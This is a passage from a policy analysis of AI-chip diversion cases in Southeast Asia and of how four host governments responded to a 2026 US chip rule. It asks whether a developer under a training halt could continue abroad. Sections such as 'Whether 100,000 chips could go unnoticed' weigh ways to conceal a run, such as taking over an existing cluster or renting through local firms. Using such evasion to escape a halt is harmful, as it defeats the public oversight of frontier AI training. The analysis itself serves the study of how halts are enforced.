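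Singapore says it got little American help. Its police had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 for information about Supermicro, whose servers they believed were involved. Supermicro says that it has responded to every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

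The Justice Department had its own case to protect, having charged a Supermicro co-founder and two other men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the department, when asked about Singapore's complaint, pointed only to its announcement of those charges. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, declined to speculate and said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

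Both governments wanted to know where the servers had gone, but they investigated the same company for months without telling each other. A halted project might benefit from similar delays if prosecutors needed evidence from abroad. It would benefit much less if the home state had already published the order and the developer's name.

Malaysia began looking into Speedmatrix much later. On 10 November 2026, after news reports about Huang's ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), the investment minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation. His reasons were that there was no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether the company's chips had left the country, and that it had never cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary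 over possible AI chip diversion*.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, The Straits Times reported. Singapore says it did seek information from the countries where the servers went. It may have asked informally, or about other companies in the same investigation.

On 23 November BIS added seven companies to its Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba that had lent money to Speedmatrix. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS was making an administrative judgement about risk and did not have to prove that any of the seven had diverted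 chips. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted any and plans to challenge the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The listing may also leave Megaspeed able to get foreign-made chips, which would include most of Nvidia's. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the US National Security Council, says the listing would not prevent this because BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. The company's suppliers would still need licences under the November rule, however.

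### The rack found in Shanghai

The clearest evidence that chips moved from Malaysia to China concerns a single server rack. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang had a Gigabyte server system with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Bloomberg identified the system from serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to equipment it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*).

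Gigabyte did not name the customer, but said it had obtained the necessary export permits and that the buyer had agreed not to resell the system to restricted destinations. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reports that the buyer is not one of the seven blacklisted companies. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Gigabyte's records support the sale to Malaysia, but it is still unknown who sent the rack to Shanghai.

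There may be much more equipment like it. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of companies linked to Huang using up to $270 million in AI equipment to raise money. Much of that equipment was listed at the same data centre, but the records do not show that all of it was restricted or had come through Southeast Asia.

Malaysia's investment minister responded by asking Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. The government evidently did not have a complete list. Malaysia lets companies import AI chips without a licence, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American ones. If the rack left Malaysia without that permit after it was delivered in late 2025, whoever exported it probably broke Malaysian rules as well as American ones.

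### Chinese developers using chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand

Other Chinese developers reportedly used the chips where they were. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, which would be about 2,400 chips at eight per server. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law.

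Indonesia's best-known case is similar in size. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that the Shanghai AI company INF Tech had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the hardware for roughly $100 million.

Neither arrangement required sending chips to China, and on the usual reading of the rules both rentals were lawful at the time. Under BIS's new interpretation, the legality of the Indonesian deal might depend on whether INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power, and the same question applies to the engineers' trip to Malaysia. These are the closest known parallels to a halted project renting chips from abroad, and they show that a foreign developer could get a few thousand advanced chips in either country without much difficulty.

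The Thai case rests on Michael Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot. On 22 July 2026 he wrote that the company had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He presented no public evidence (Exame, *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções*, 2026). As reported, he did not name a Thai data centre or give a number of chips, so we cannot tell how much of Kimi K3's training, if any, took place in Thailand.

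Kratsios presented both as violations, but the law treats them differently. A Chinese company needed an American licence to buy GB300 servers, and a US government memo had restated that rule in May 2026. Using the chips in Thailand was probably lawful, though the same doubt applies to it as to the Indonesian deal.

### Who found out

| Case | Reported size | How it came to light | Delay | Standing in December 2026 |
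|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia and others, Singapore | 917 servers in one set of charges | Anonymous tip-off to Singapore | About 15 months from the first alleged offence | Charges; the main defendants contest them |
| Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | At least $4.6 billion of imports; amount diverted unknown | US investigation in 2024, separate Singapore one in 2025 | One to two years after Megaspeed took its present name | Blacklisted; investigations continue |
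| Rack in Shanghai | 72 chips | Bloomberg, from Chinese documents | About a year | Maker confirms the sale to Malaysia; exporter unknown |
| Engineers in Malaysia | About 300 servers | *The Wall Street Journal* | About three months | Press report; rental probably lawful |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | About 2,300 chips | *The Wall Street Journal* | Not known | Press report; rental probably lawful |
| Moonshot in Thailand | Not known | White House official | About a week after Kimi K3's release | Allegation without public evidence |

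Singapore is the only host that started an investigation before a foreign government or newspaper had publicly identified the companies involved, and it needed a tip-off to do so. Journalists and American officials exposed the other cases.

This list may make the hosts look less observant than they are, because an official who noticed a Chinese tenant renting chips lawfully had no reason to announce it. The list also omits cases that nobody has discovered, so the true delays could be longer.

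Malaysian officials probably knew who some of the large tenants were, but not what they did with their chips. Officials visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, and the company's corporate filings listed $2.14 billion of assets. But Malaysian law did not require anyone to report the end users, and in November 2026 officials were still asking customs whether the chips were in the country.

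An inspector could count every chip and confirm that the right servers are in the right racks without learning whether the servers are running a chatbot or training a frontier model. When BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, it checked goods, documents and the declared end use. To enforce a halt, inspectors would also need access to the customer's records or software.

### Whether 100,000 chips could go unnoticed

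Megaspeed's imports were on about the same scale as the example cluster. If each chip cost $40,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would amount to 92,000 to 115,000 chips. The company operated under its new name for over three years before the United States blacklisted it.

Megaspeed avoided serious punishment for about two years, but it did not go unnoticed for that long. Chen writes that it advertised remote access on its website, and American investigators were interested in it by 2024. Nvidia cut it off in June 2025, but BIS took another 17 months to put it on the Entity List. In that time, the example cluster could have finished five 90-day training runs.

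A halted project could not count on the same delay. Megaspeed was one chip buyer among many, and investigators first had to work out whether it had done anything wrong. But the home state would know the halted developer's name, senior engineers and usual cloud suppliers from the day of the halt order. Engineers leaving for Johor would raise suspicion before they had trained anything.

The hardware would also be easier to notice. Megaspeed's imports arrived over more than two years and went to several sites, and its Indonesian subsidiary also imported Nvidia hardware. A frontier training run, by contrast, needs all its chips in one place. Large clusters can be built quickly, since xAI built one of over 100,000 H100s in the United States in 122 days with Supermicro's help. But the example cluster would need a large electricity connection and at least one large building visible in satellite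 images.

The project's best chance of staying hidden would be to take over a cluster that was already running. The building would look the same from above, and the electricity company would see a similar load. If the chips' owner let the project use them remotely, the landlord might not notice a change. The owner would know, because a single customer would be asking for nearly all of its chips.

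A few people would therefore need to keep quiet for three months. The Singapore investigation began with one anonymous tip, and the fleeing developer would have left behind colleagues who knew what it had been working on. The engineers' trip to Malaysia also reached the press in about three months, although in that case the developer was using only a few thousand chips and probably breaking no law.

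The project might still finish before anyone could stop it. If Kratsios's account of Kimi K3 is accurate, the White House made its accusation only after Moonshot had trained and released the model. Even if American agencies knew earlier, they evidently did not prevent the training. If a halted developer kept its model private, there would be no release to reveal the project. If the halt was meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, punishment after the training run would come too late.

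### Quiet business and open defiance

The host governments' tolerance of Chinese customers is weak evidence that they would shelter a halted project. Most of the known rentals were legal, they brought in money, and for years Washington did not ban them, so a government could allow them without making a decision. If the United States named a halted developer and asked Malaysia to stop it, Malaysia could no longer say it did not know about the project.

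The cases suggest that public pressure works quickly. Malaysia said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, then began checking the company's chips within three days, apparently without a formal American request. Within weeks, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would comply with the new American rules on data centres. Wong offered to help American officials check chips in Singapore. Both countries depend on further supplies of those chips, so they would probably respond similarly to an order about one foreign company.

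Singapore's cooperation with Washington had limits, however. It let Huang leave because it could not prove an offence, although American officials suspected her of far more. It also says it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its police acted against the Aperia Group because the companies had allegedly lied to their suppliers. The police would need a similar offence under Singapore law to charge the founders of a halted project.

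Founders who were honest about their identity might not be committing fraud, but they would have to find a chip owner, a landlord and a bank willing to deal with a company openly defying the United States. If they gave a false name or purpose to get the chips, they could face the same fraud charge as Aperia's officers, which carries up to 20 years in prison for each count.

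## How the four governments have answered American pressure

All four governments replied publicly within two weeks of the American chip rule of 16 November 2026, and none defied it. Most of the replies were statements by ministers. Statements do not stop a training run, so the laws the four countries already have, and whether anyone enforces them, would matter more to a halted project.

### Malaysia's controls on chips

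Malaysia had one relevant control before November. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The requirement adds to the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's main law on sensitive exports.

Malaysia has no matching permit for imports. A developer could bring 100,000 chips to Johor, train a model and leave the chips there for good without needing Malaysia's permission for them.

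Because of this gap, officials lack basic facts. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment and trade minister, told parliament on 1 December. He has asked the United States for a list of buyers so that customs can record the equipment and check whether it later leaves, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Without such records the export permit is hard to enforce, because customs officers can stop a crate labelled as AI servers but cannot tell that a rack is missing from Johor if nobody recorded its arrival.

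Officials know little about the customers either. In late November the ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. The Jakarta Post reported that Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. A colocation operator may not even know who ultimately uses the chips in its building. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL data centre in Johor. In that arrangement, different companies owned the building, ran the chips and used them.

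The government's remedy is a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which the Digital Ministry expects to bring to parliament in 2027. Johari intends to use the new disclosure requirements to collect information about customers and the number of imported GPUs. But operators would have to declare only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, so Washington would largely decide which chips Malaysia counts. A project that used Huawei chips might have nothing to declare, although BIS considers at least some of those chips subject to its rules too. A project that finished its training run before the law took effect would not have to declare anything.

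### What Malaysia has told operators to do

Johari said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the American rule. His ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Six days later the ministry had still sent no official notice because it was waiting for that explanation. On 25 November the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" when asked about the American curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

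Malaysia was more specific about the companies that the United States blacklisted on 23 November. Within days it pledged to tell operators not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services. By 1 December it said it had asked data centres not to do business with them, according to HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*.

This is the closest any of the four governments has come to what a halt would require. Malaysia's government asked landlords to drop Speedmatrix even though it was a paying tenant, no court had convicted it, and the government had not finished its own checks. But as reported, this was a request, with no stated penalty for a landlord that refused.

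Malaysia has been slower to act against anyone itself. A deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with customs and other enforcement agencies, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). A day earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in violation of American rules. He wanted to know who had done it and to see the shipping manifests, saying "We cannot simply accuse," CNA reported.

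That is a fair standard, but it would help a project that rented its chips discreetly through a local company. The United States would have to find out which building the project was using and convince Malaysia of it. If the project operated openly, Johari's objection would no longer apply, because the halt order and the developer's name would supply most of the evidence.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set one limit on cooperation. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stop companies from China or any other country from investing and producing chips there. He was not rejecting the November rule, which restricts the supply and use of American chips but does not prevent anyone from building a chip factory. On the same day, one of his ministers was asking Washington for help in enforcing that rule. Anwar objected to shutting out a whole country's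 companies, which an order against one American developer would not do.

### The export-control clause in Malaysia's trade agreement

Malaysia also made a written promise in an agreement that Anwar and President Trump signed on 26 October 2025, which exchanged better access to the Malaysian market for lower American tariffs. In Article 5.2, as published in *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* by MITI, Johari's ministry, Malaysia undertakes to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them. Unilateral controls, which a country adopts by itself rather than with other suppliers, include the November rule.

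The words "in force" could refer to the controls that existed in October 2025 or to whatever controls the United States has at any given time. If they mean the latter, Malaysia promised to follow the November rule a year before BIS issued it.

The ministry reads the whole article much more narrowly. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes Article 5.2 as a commitment to cooperate on trade in sensitive goods and technology, and adds that any implementation is subject to Malaysian law and that Malaysia keeps the power to decide. The article partly supports this reading, since Malaysia is to act "through its domestic regulatory process". But the ministry's explanation leaves out the promise to align, which goes further than cooperation. The American summary, USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal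 Trade*, also mentions only cooperation on export controls.

Three other provisions of the agreement could affect a halted project:

- Malaysia agreed to cooperate with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List, as far as its own laws allow.
- It agreed to explore a way of reviewing foreign investment for national security risks. A halted developer that re-founded itself in Malaysia with foreign money could come under such a review.
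- If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it may take this into account when it administers its export controls.

The last provision resembles the November rule, under which BIS considers a country's cooperation when it decides on chip licences. Malaysia therefore has a reason to cooperate even when it has no obligation to.

The agreement could also make it a little harder for Malaysia to start licensing chip imports. Article 2.1 bars Malaysia from using import licences in a way that restricts American goods. But a simple register of imports would probably be acceptable, and Nvidia chips from Taiwanese factories may not count as American goods.

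It is unclear whether any of this binds Malaysia today. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists no implementation date for the American side's commitments. But Malaysian ministers have not needed the agreement to justify following the November rule. According to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, Johari argued that companies that want to stay in the market must follow American regulations.

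The agreement was also unpopular with some Malaysians. The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reports that the then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, defended it to lawmakers as the reality of dealing with the country's biggest trading partner. Critics could also accuse the government of surrender if it closed a data centre on American instructions. The government would probably prefer to justify the closure under Malaysian law, for example by citing a false statement in a permit application.

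### Singapore

Singapore has its own export-control law and does not enforce other countries' controls. But it has done the most of the four governments by bringing the server-fraud charges, all under Singapore law.

Singapore's government replied to the November rule within a day. In a joint statement on 17 November, two ministries said that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to circumvent or violate "the laws of other countries", such as export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. An American halt would also be another country's law, so the wording would cover a Singapore-registered company that continued a halted training run in Johor.

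Saying that Singapore does "not condone" something is weaker than banning it, and the ministries promised action only against companies that break Singapore's own laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further the same day, promising "clear and firm" action also against businesses that use Singapore to get round foreign export controls, The Straits Times reported. He did not explain what Singapore could do to a company that had broken only a foreign rule. Singapore warned Alice Huang and sent her away, which suggests that it would use its immigration powers if it had no grounds to prosecute.

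Singapore mainly wants to keep buying advanced chips. Wong said the country could manage losing some trade in chips that Singapore companies order for delivery elsewhere, and was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres use in Singapore. Officials describe their goal as *trusted access*. On 17 November Josephine Teo, the digital minister, and Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, agreed to work out practical arrangements for it but announced no terms. Wong's offer to help American officials inspect chips in Singapore is probably part of what Singapore would give in return.

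Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has said the United States wants Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to Chen. Chen thinks Singapore should do more before the United States asks, for example by identifying Megaspeed's network there and proposing joint work on regulation. A government trying to set that standard would find it especially awkward to explain why it had let a halted project stay.

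A halted developer might already have people in Singapore. Teo said she was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued to set up activities there, and promised to help them expand, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. An existing office would give a fleeing developer a registered company, bank accounts and staff with visas, but the authorities would also know where to find it. If only one of these companies were under a halt, Singapore would have to consider how that company's rivals would react if Singapore let it carry on.

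### Thailand

Shortly before the rule came out, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that problems with American policy were unlikely to affect Thailand, according to a report of 13 November. He expected Chinese investors and American semiconductor suppliers to keep investing hundreds of billions of baht there (UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家：資料中心投資恐延宕*).

The vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, was more cautious after the rule came out. She told CNBC that the government would look closely at data centres buying advanced chips from abroad and would take action if any sent the chips on to another country, according to The Thaiger. She also said Thailand would have to talk to the United States to make sure chips kept coming. The central bank's spokeswoman, Chayawadee Chai-Anant, described the rule as a demand for extra documents rather than a ban (UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片出口管制 泰國央行：影響仍待評估*).

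It is less clear what Thailand could do to a company that ignored Kirida's warning. Maria Monica Wihardja, a fellow at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, says Thailand has not yet fully implemented its framework for controlling strategic goods, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. Thuntee Sukchotrat, who runs a Thai software company, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the country has the agencies and security standards but has not shown that it can oversee the use of controlled chips. He pointed out that someone may log in through an authorised account while another company benefits from the computing. Inspectors would have the same difficulty with a halted project that rented computing through a local firm.

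Thailand's electricity policy may give it more control than its chip policy. Early in November the cabinet approved a system that sorts data centres into seven classes by power use. Sites of 20 MW or more are supposed to be in industrial zones, and existing projects must also follow the relevant rules, according to UDN's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局 泰國資料中心協會：台灣具優勢*. The 200 MW example cluster would be ten times that threshold, so officials would have to consider it before it got any power.

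The government has only just begun allocating electricity under this system. Supparat Sivapetchranat, vice-president of the Thai data-centre association, thinks the timing was lucky, because most operators can still change their mix of customers to suit the American rule. If Thailand had allocated the power six months earlier, more of them might already have signed contracts with Chinese companies. A developer from the United States could be the kind of replacement customer they want. But Supparat says the fastest construction in Southeast Asia takes about ten months, so a halted developer would need an operator that had already started building.

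### Indonesia

Indonesia was the most openly defensive of the four. Communications and digital minister Meutya Hafid said on 17 November that the country's use of AI chips was in line with international law. She called Indonesia a friend of the United States but also a nonaligned country, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026).

The Government Communications Agency sounded more cooperative a day later. CNA reported that it offered technical talks and said it expected companies in Indonesia to comply with applicable trade and export-control requirements. But it promised legal action only over violations of Indonesian law.

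On 27 November Meutya announced three steps, according to JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). The ministries would agree a common position, the government would strengthen enforcement and its oversight of digital infrastructure, and Indonesia would discuss the rule with Washington. As part of enforcement, she urged data-centre operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. The ministry calls the second check *Know Your Customer's Workload*.

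This could matter more to a halted project than any control on shipments, because an operator that knew its customers' workloads could recognise a frontier training run. But for now the ministry only encourages operators to ask about workloads. A customer could also give a false answer, and an operator that rents out whole servers may have no technical way to check.

Indonesia has the weakest law of the four. Wihardja says it is the only country without a dedicated framework for strategic trade, and that it relies instead on separate customs, import-export and industry rules. An importer may therefore be able to re-export a controlled chip without clear legal consequences. The government says it is developing a framework. M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, has urged it to use import data to find out how many AI chips are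 arriving and which data centres operate them. His advice suggests that the government has not yet compiled this information.

Little is known about enforcement, and the reports conflict. The Straits Times reported that Indonesian police had searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and had found server racks but no GPUs. The next day the police confirmed the request but said they had not yet conducted any searches, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). If the police are right, a halted developer might have some time in Indonesia before an American request led to action, but if the newspaper is right, Indonesian police are willing to enter a company's premises for the FBI.

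### How the four compare

| | First reply to the rule | Relevant law in force | Reported action | Room kept for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 18 November: operators should comply | Permit to export American AI chips; none to import them | Asked operators to drop blacklisted firms; reviewing shipments | Rejects conditions that bar Chinese investment in chip production |
| Singapore | 17 November: studying the rule and seeking trusted access | Own export controls and fraud law | Charges in the server cases; helped with a US inspection in 2025 | Wants access for "legitimate" companies; no public stand on Chinese customers |
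| Thailand | Later in November: will check importers and talk to Washington | Strategic-goods controls not fully implemented | No specific case reported | Expects Chinese investment to continue |
| Indonesia | 17 November: has broken no international law but will talk | No dedicated strategic-trade law | Police confirm an FBI request; accounts of a search conflict | Stresses that it is nonaligned |

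The four governments responded at about the same speed, at least in what they said. Singapore is best able to enforce a decision because it knows what is in its data centres and has already brought difficult cases. Malaysia has promised the most, in the trade agreement and in its ministers' statements, but it has far more chips to monitor than Singapore and much less information about them.

Thailand and Indonesia have promised less, and there is less public information about both. Neither has reported using its own law against a company over diverted chips. It is unclear whether either has accepted an export-control clause like Malaysia's in its trade talks with the United States.

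Cooperation has not yet brought any of them an obvious reward. Nvidia reportedly paused server shipments to all four countries in late November, despite Singapore's record of prosecutions. The pause might end sooner for governments that satisfy Washington, but nobody has said it will.

China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the November rule, and the commerce ministry indicated that Beijing could retaliate, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. They directed their criticism at Washington, but a host that went beyond the American rule and expelled Chinese tenants on its own initiative might attract some of it.

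### Would a host that obeys on chips also obey on a halt?

The governments' quick acceptance of the chip rule does not mean they would also help to enforce an American halt. Accepting the rule protects a host's own supply of chips and requires little work from it, because American companies and their suppliers carry out most of the rule by refusing to ship. If a halted project were already training on chips in Johor, somebody in Malaysia would have to end a lease or cut off the electricity, and the country would lose a paying tenant.

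The laws would also be hard to apply to a halt on AI training. A project that honestly rented legally imported chips and left them in place would break neither Malaysia's permit rule nor the Singapore law behind the server charges. Article 5.2 of the trade agreement would not directly help, because an order to stop training is not an export control.

The United States could get round this by turning the halt into a dispute about chips. BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it considers the company's activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. If BIS listed the re-founded developer, Malaysia could make the same request of its data centres as it made over Speedmatrix, without recognising the halt. The promise in Article 5.2 to cooperate over listed companies would also apply if the agreement is in force.

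This makes the Speedmatrix request better evidence than the general promises to follow American rules. Malaysia was willing to have landlords turn away a paying customer, and it said so within days. It was still acting to protect its chip supply, but Washington could create the same motive in a halt by threatening to refuse licences for future shipments if Malaysia did not act.

The same case shows how a host could comply too late. DayOne, Speedmatrix's landlord, planned to end its contracts within 90 days, which is as long as the training run in the example. A halted project that received the same notice on its first day could finish its model before it had to leave. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, which lasts at most 45 days, would have expired by halfway through the notice period. To enforce a halt, the host would have to make the landlord cut the project off at once, and none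 of the four governments has promised anything like that.

A halt would in one respect be easier for the hosts to accept than the chip rule. The chip rule forces them to choose between American chips and Chinese customers, which is why Anwar, Anutin and Meutya were all careful not to exclude China. If the halted developer were American and had no Chinese money behind it, a host could close the project without offending Beijing. The host might also share the concern behind the order. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would endanger Malaysians as well as Americans, whereas the chip rule mainly protects an American advantage over China.

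A host could doubt the danger was real, particularly if the halted company's American competitors were still training. It might then ask for evidence, as Johari did over re-exports, but the American government might be unwilling to share classified findings about a model. Singapore's complaint that American agencies ignored its requests for information about Supermicro suggests that such an exchange could fail even between friendly governments.

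All of this evidence concerns the United States, which can withhold the chips that the four countries need. British and European governments lack that power, so a host could refuse to enforce a halt they ordered and still receive Nvidia chips, unless Washington supported the order.

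## What a host would gain and what it would risk

A government that let a halted project continue would be betting that the country would gain more from the project than it would lose from anything the United States might do in response. Malaysia publishes more figures on these potential gains and losses than the other three countries, so its case is the easiest to work out.

### What data centres have brought Malaysia

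Malaysia approved RM350.4 billion ($85 billion) of investment in the first nine months of 2026, including RM123.5 billion for data-centre and cloud projects, according to The Straits Times. Approved investments are still only plans, and much of the money will go abroad to pay for equipment. AMRO, a regional office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, estimates in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that about 30% of the value added from building and equipping a data centre stays in Malaysia, mostly through construction. Once the site is running, about 70% of the value added from its operating costs stays, mainly as rent and utility payments.

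The income so far is modest. Data centres were projected to contribute RM14.1 billion to Malaysia's economy in 2025, according to TechNode's *大马25年获批投资出炉* (2026), or 0.7% if the economy is worth roughly RM2 trillion. Builders won a record RM18.2 billion of data-centre contracts in 2026, according to The Business Times.

Data centres have created few jobs for the money invested. Bernama reported 1,429 jobs from the 143 projects that Malaysia approved between 2021 and June 2025. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* gives a more optimistic forecast for projects that passed the federal Task Force, and says Malaysians should fill 89% of the high-skilled posts. Factories create far more jobs for the money, according to figures in Malay Mail's *Malaysia’s 1Q 2026 approved investments hit RM92.8b as domestic inflows strengthen* (2026).

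| Approved projects | Investment | Expected jobs | Jobs per RM1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 data centres, 2021 to June 2025 | RM144.4 billion | 1,429 | 10 |
| 27 data centres, as of July 2026 | RM226.0 billion | 4,053 | 18 |
| Manufacturing, first quarter of 2026 | RM24.1 billion | 30,468 | 1,264 |

A minister conceded in October that the number of data centre jobs is not proportional to the investment, according to Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026). AMRO estimates that a typical data centre has 30 to 50 permanent staff, though outside firms also get maintenance work.

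Ng Sze Han, Selangor's investment chief, told Reuters that data centres had historically "delivered limited spillover to the local economy" (carried by Khaleej Times). Selangor approved 39 projects between 2021 and 2025 and expects just over 2,400 jobs from them, about 62 each, according to Malay Mail's *Selangor exco* (2026). The state's 30% local-content rule is meant to give Malaysian companies some of the business.

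The federal government also requires data centres to have at least 30% local content. Investment minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in November that projects must use Malaysian consultants, contractors, engineers and procurement managers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国规定数据中心至少三成“本地成分”*. A halted project that put up a new building could probably meet this rule through its construction contracts. One that took over a running site would have much less to buy locally.

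The halted developer would not pay much tax either. AMRO lists incentives that let a new data-centre company deduct an extra 60 or 100% of its capital spending, or pay income tax at a special rate of 10 or 15%. The developer would probably be losing money anyway, since it would be spending heavily on a model it could not yet sell. Most of the tax would come from its landlord and the electricity company. The host would not gain the whole electricity bill either, because the utility has to buy fuel.

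Malaysia might gain more from the project's engineers than from the taxes the project paid. The country is short of skilled technical staff, partly because so many leave for Singapore. But engineers hiding from their own government would have little reason to teach local recruits, and many would probably leave once the halt ended.

### Whether the host would get advanced AI

A developer that needed shelter could offer the host use of its model or a share in the company, which ordinary data-centre tenants don't offer. Malaysia would get neither merely by having the computers in Johor.

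Zaikariah and Loo, in *AI and climate considerations*, doubt that Malaysia is getting much AI from its data-centre boom. They studied policy documents and interviewed 15 people in government, industry and elsewhere in March and April 2026. Malaysia's official AI plans cover uses such as flood forecasting, public health and traffic, which need little computing. The new data centres mainly train and run large models for foreign companies. Zaikariah and Loo warn that Malaysia may subsidise those companies' computing without gaining the ability to innovate itself.

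The same would be true of a halted project unless Malaysia bargained for more. A promise of future access would be hard to enforce against a company that could send its weights elsewhere in an afternoon. The government could insist on a copy of the weights, but it would then hold a model that another state had considered dangerous enough to stop. Shares would be easier to value. One per cent of a developer as valuable as Anthropic would be worth $13 billion on paper, but the price would collapse if the company lost its American customers, as a developer openly defying a halt probably would.

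### What the United States could take away

**Malaysia** sold RM233.7 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, about 15% of its exports, according to Malay Mail's *DoSM* (2026). The AI boom has since raised those exports sharply. In October 2026 they were more than double their level a year earlier, according to The Insider's *Экспорт Малайзии вырос на 61% и достиг рекордного уровня*.

The United States already has a tariff case open against Malaysia. The US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's blanket tariffs in February 2026, including Malaysia's 19% rate, according to Malay Mail's *Trump’s new 10pc tariffs on Malaysia* (2026). Trump now uses Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. Malaysia faces a 10% tariff over alleged forced labour in its supply chains, and the United States has indicated a range of 18 to 25% in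 a second case, over excess industrial capacity. Johari is trying to keep the total at 19% or lower and has until the first quarter of 2027 to negotiate, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. If a halted project moved to Johor during those talks, American officials could easily penalise Malaysia for sheltering it by seeking higher tariffs.

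The present tariff could also hurt Malaysia much more if the United States ended the exemption for electrical and electronic equipment and AI-related products, which VietnamPlus reports in *Malaysia accepts US 10% tariff while pursuing talks to protect businesses*. Electronics accounted for RM26.1 billion of the RM34.8 billion by which Malaysia's exports to the United States grew in 2025.

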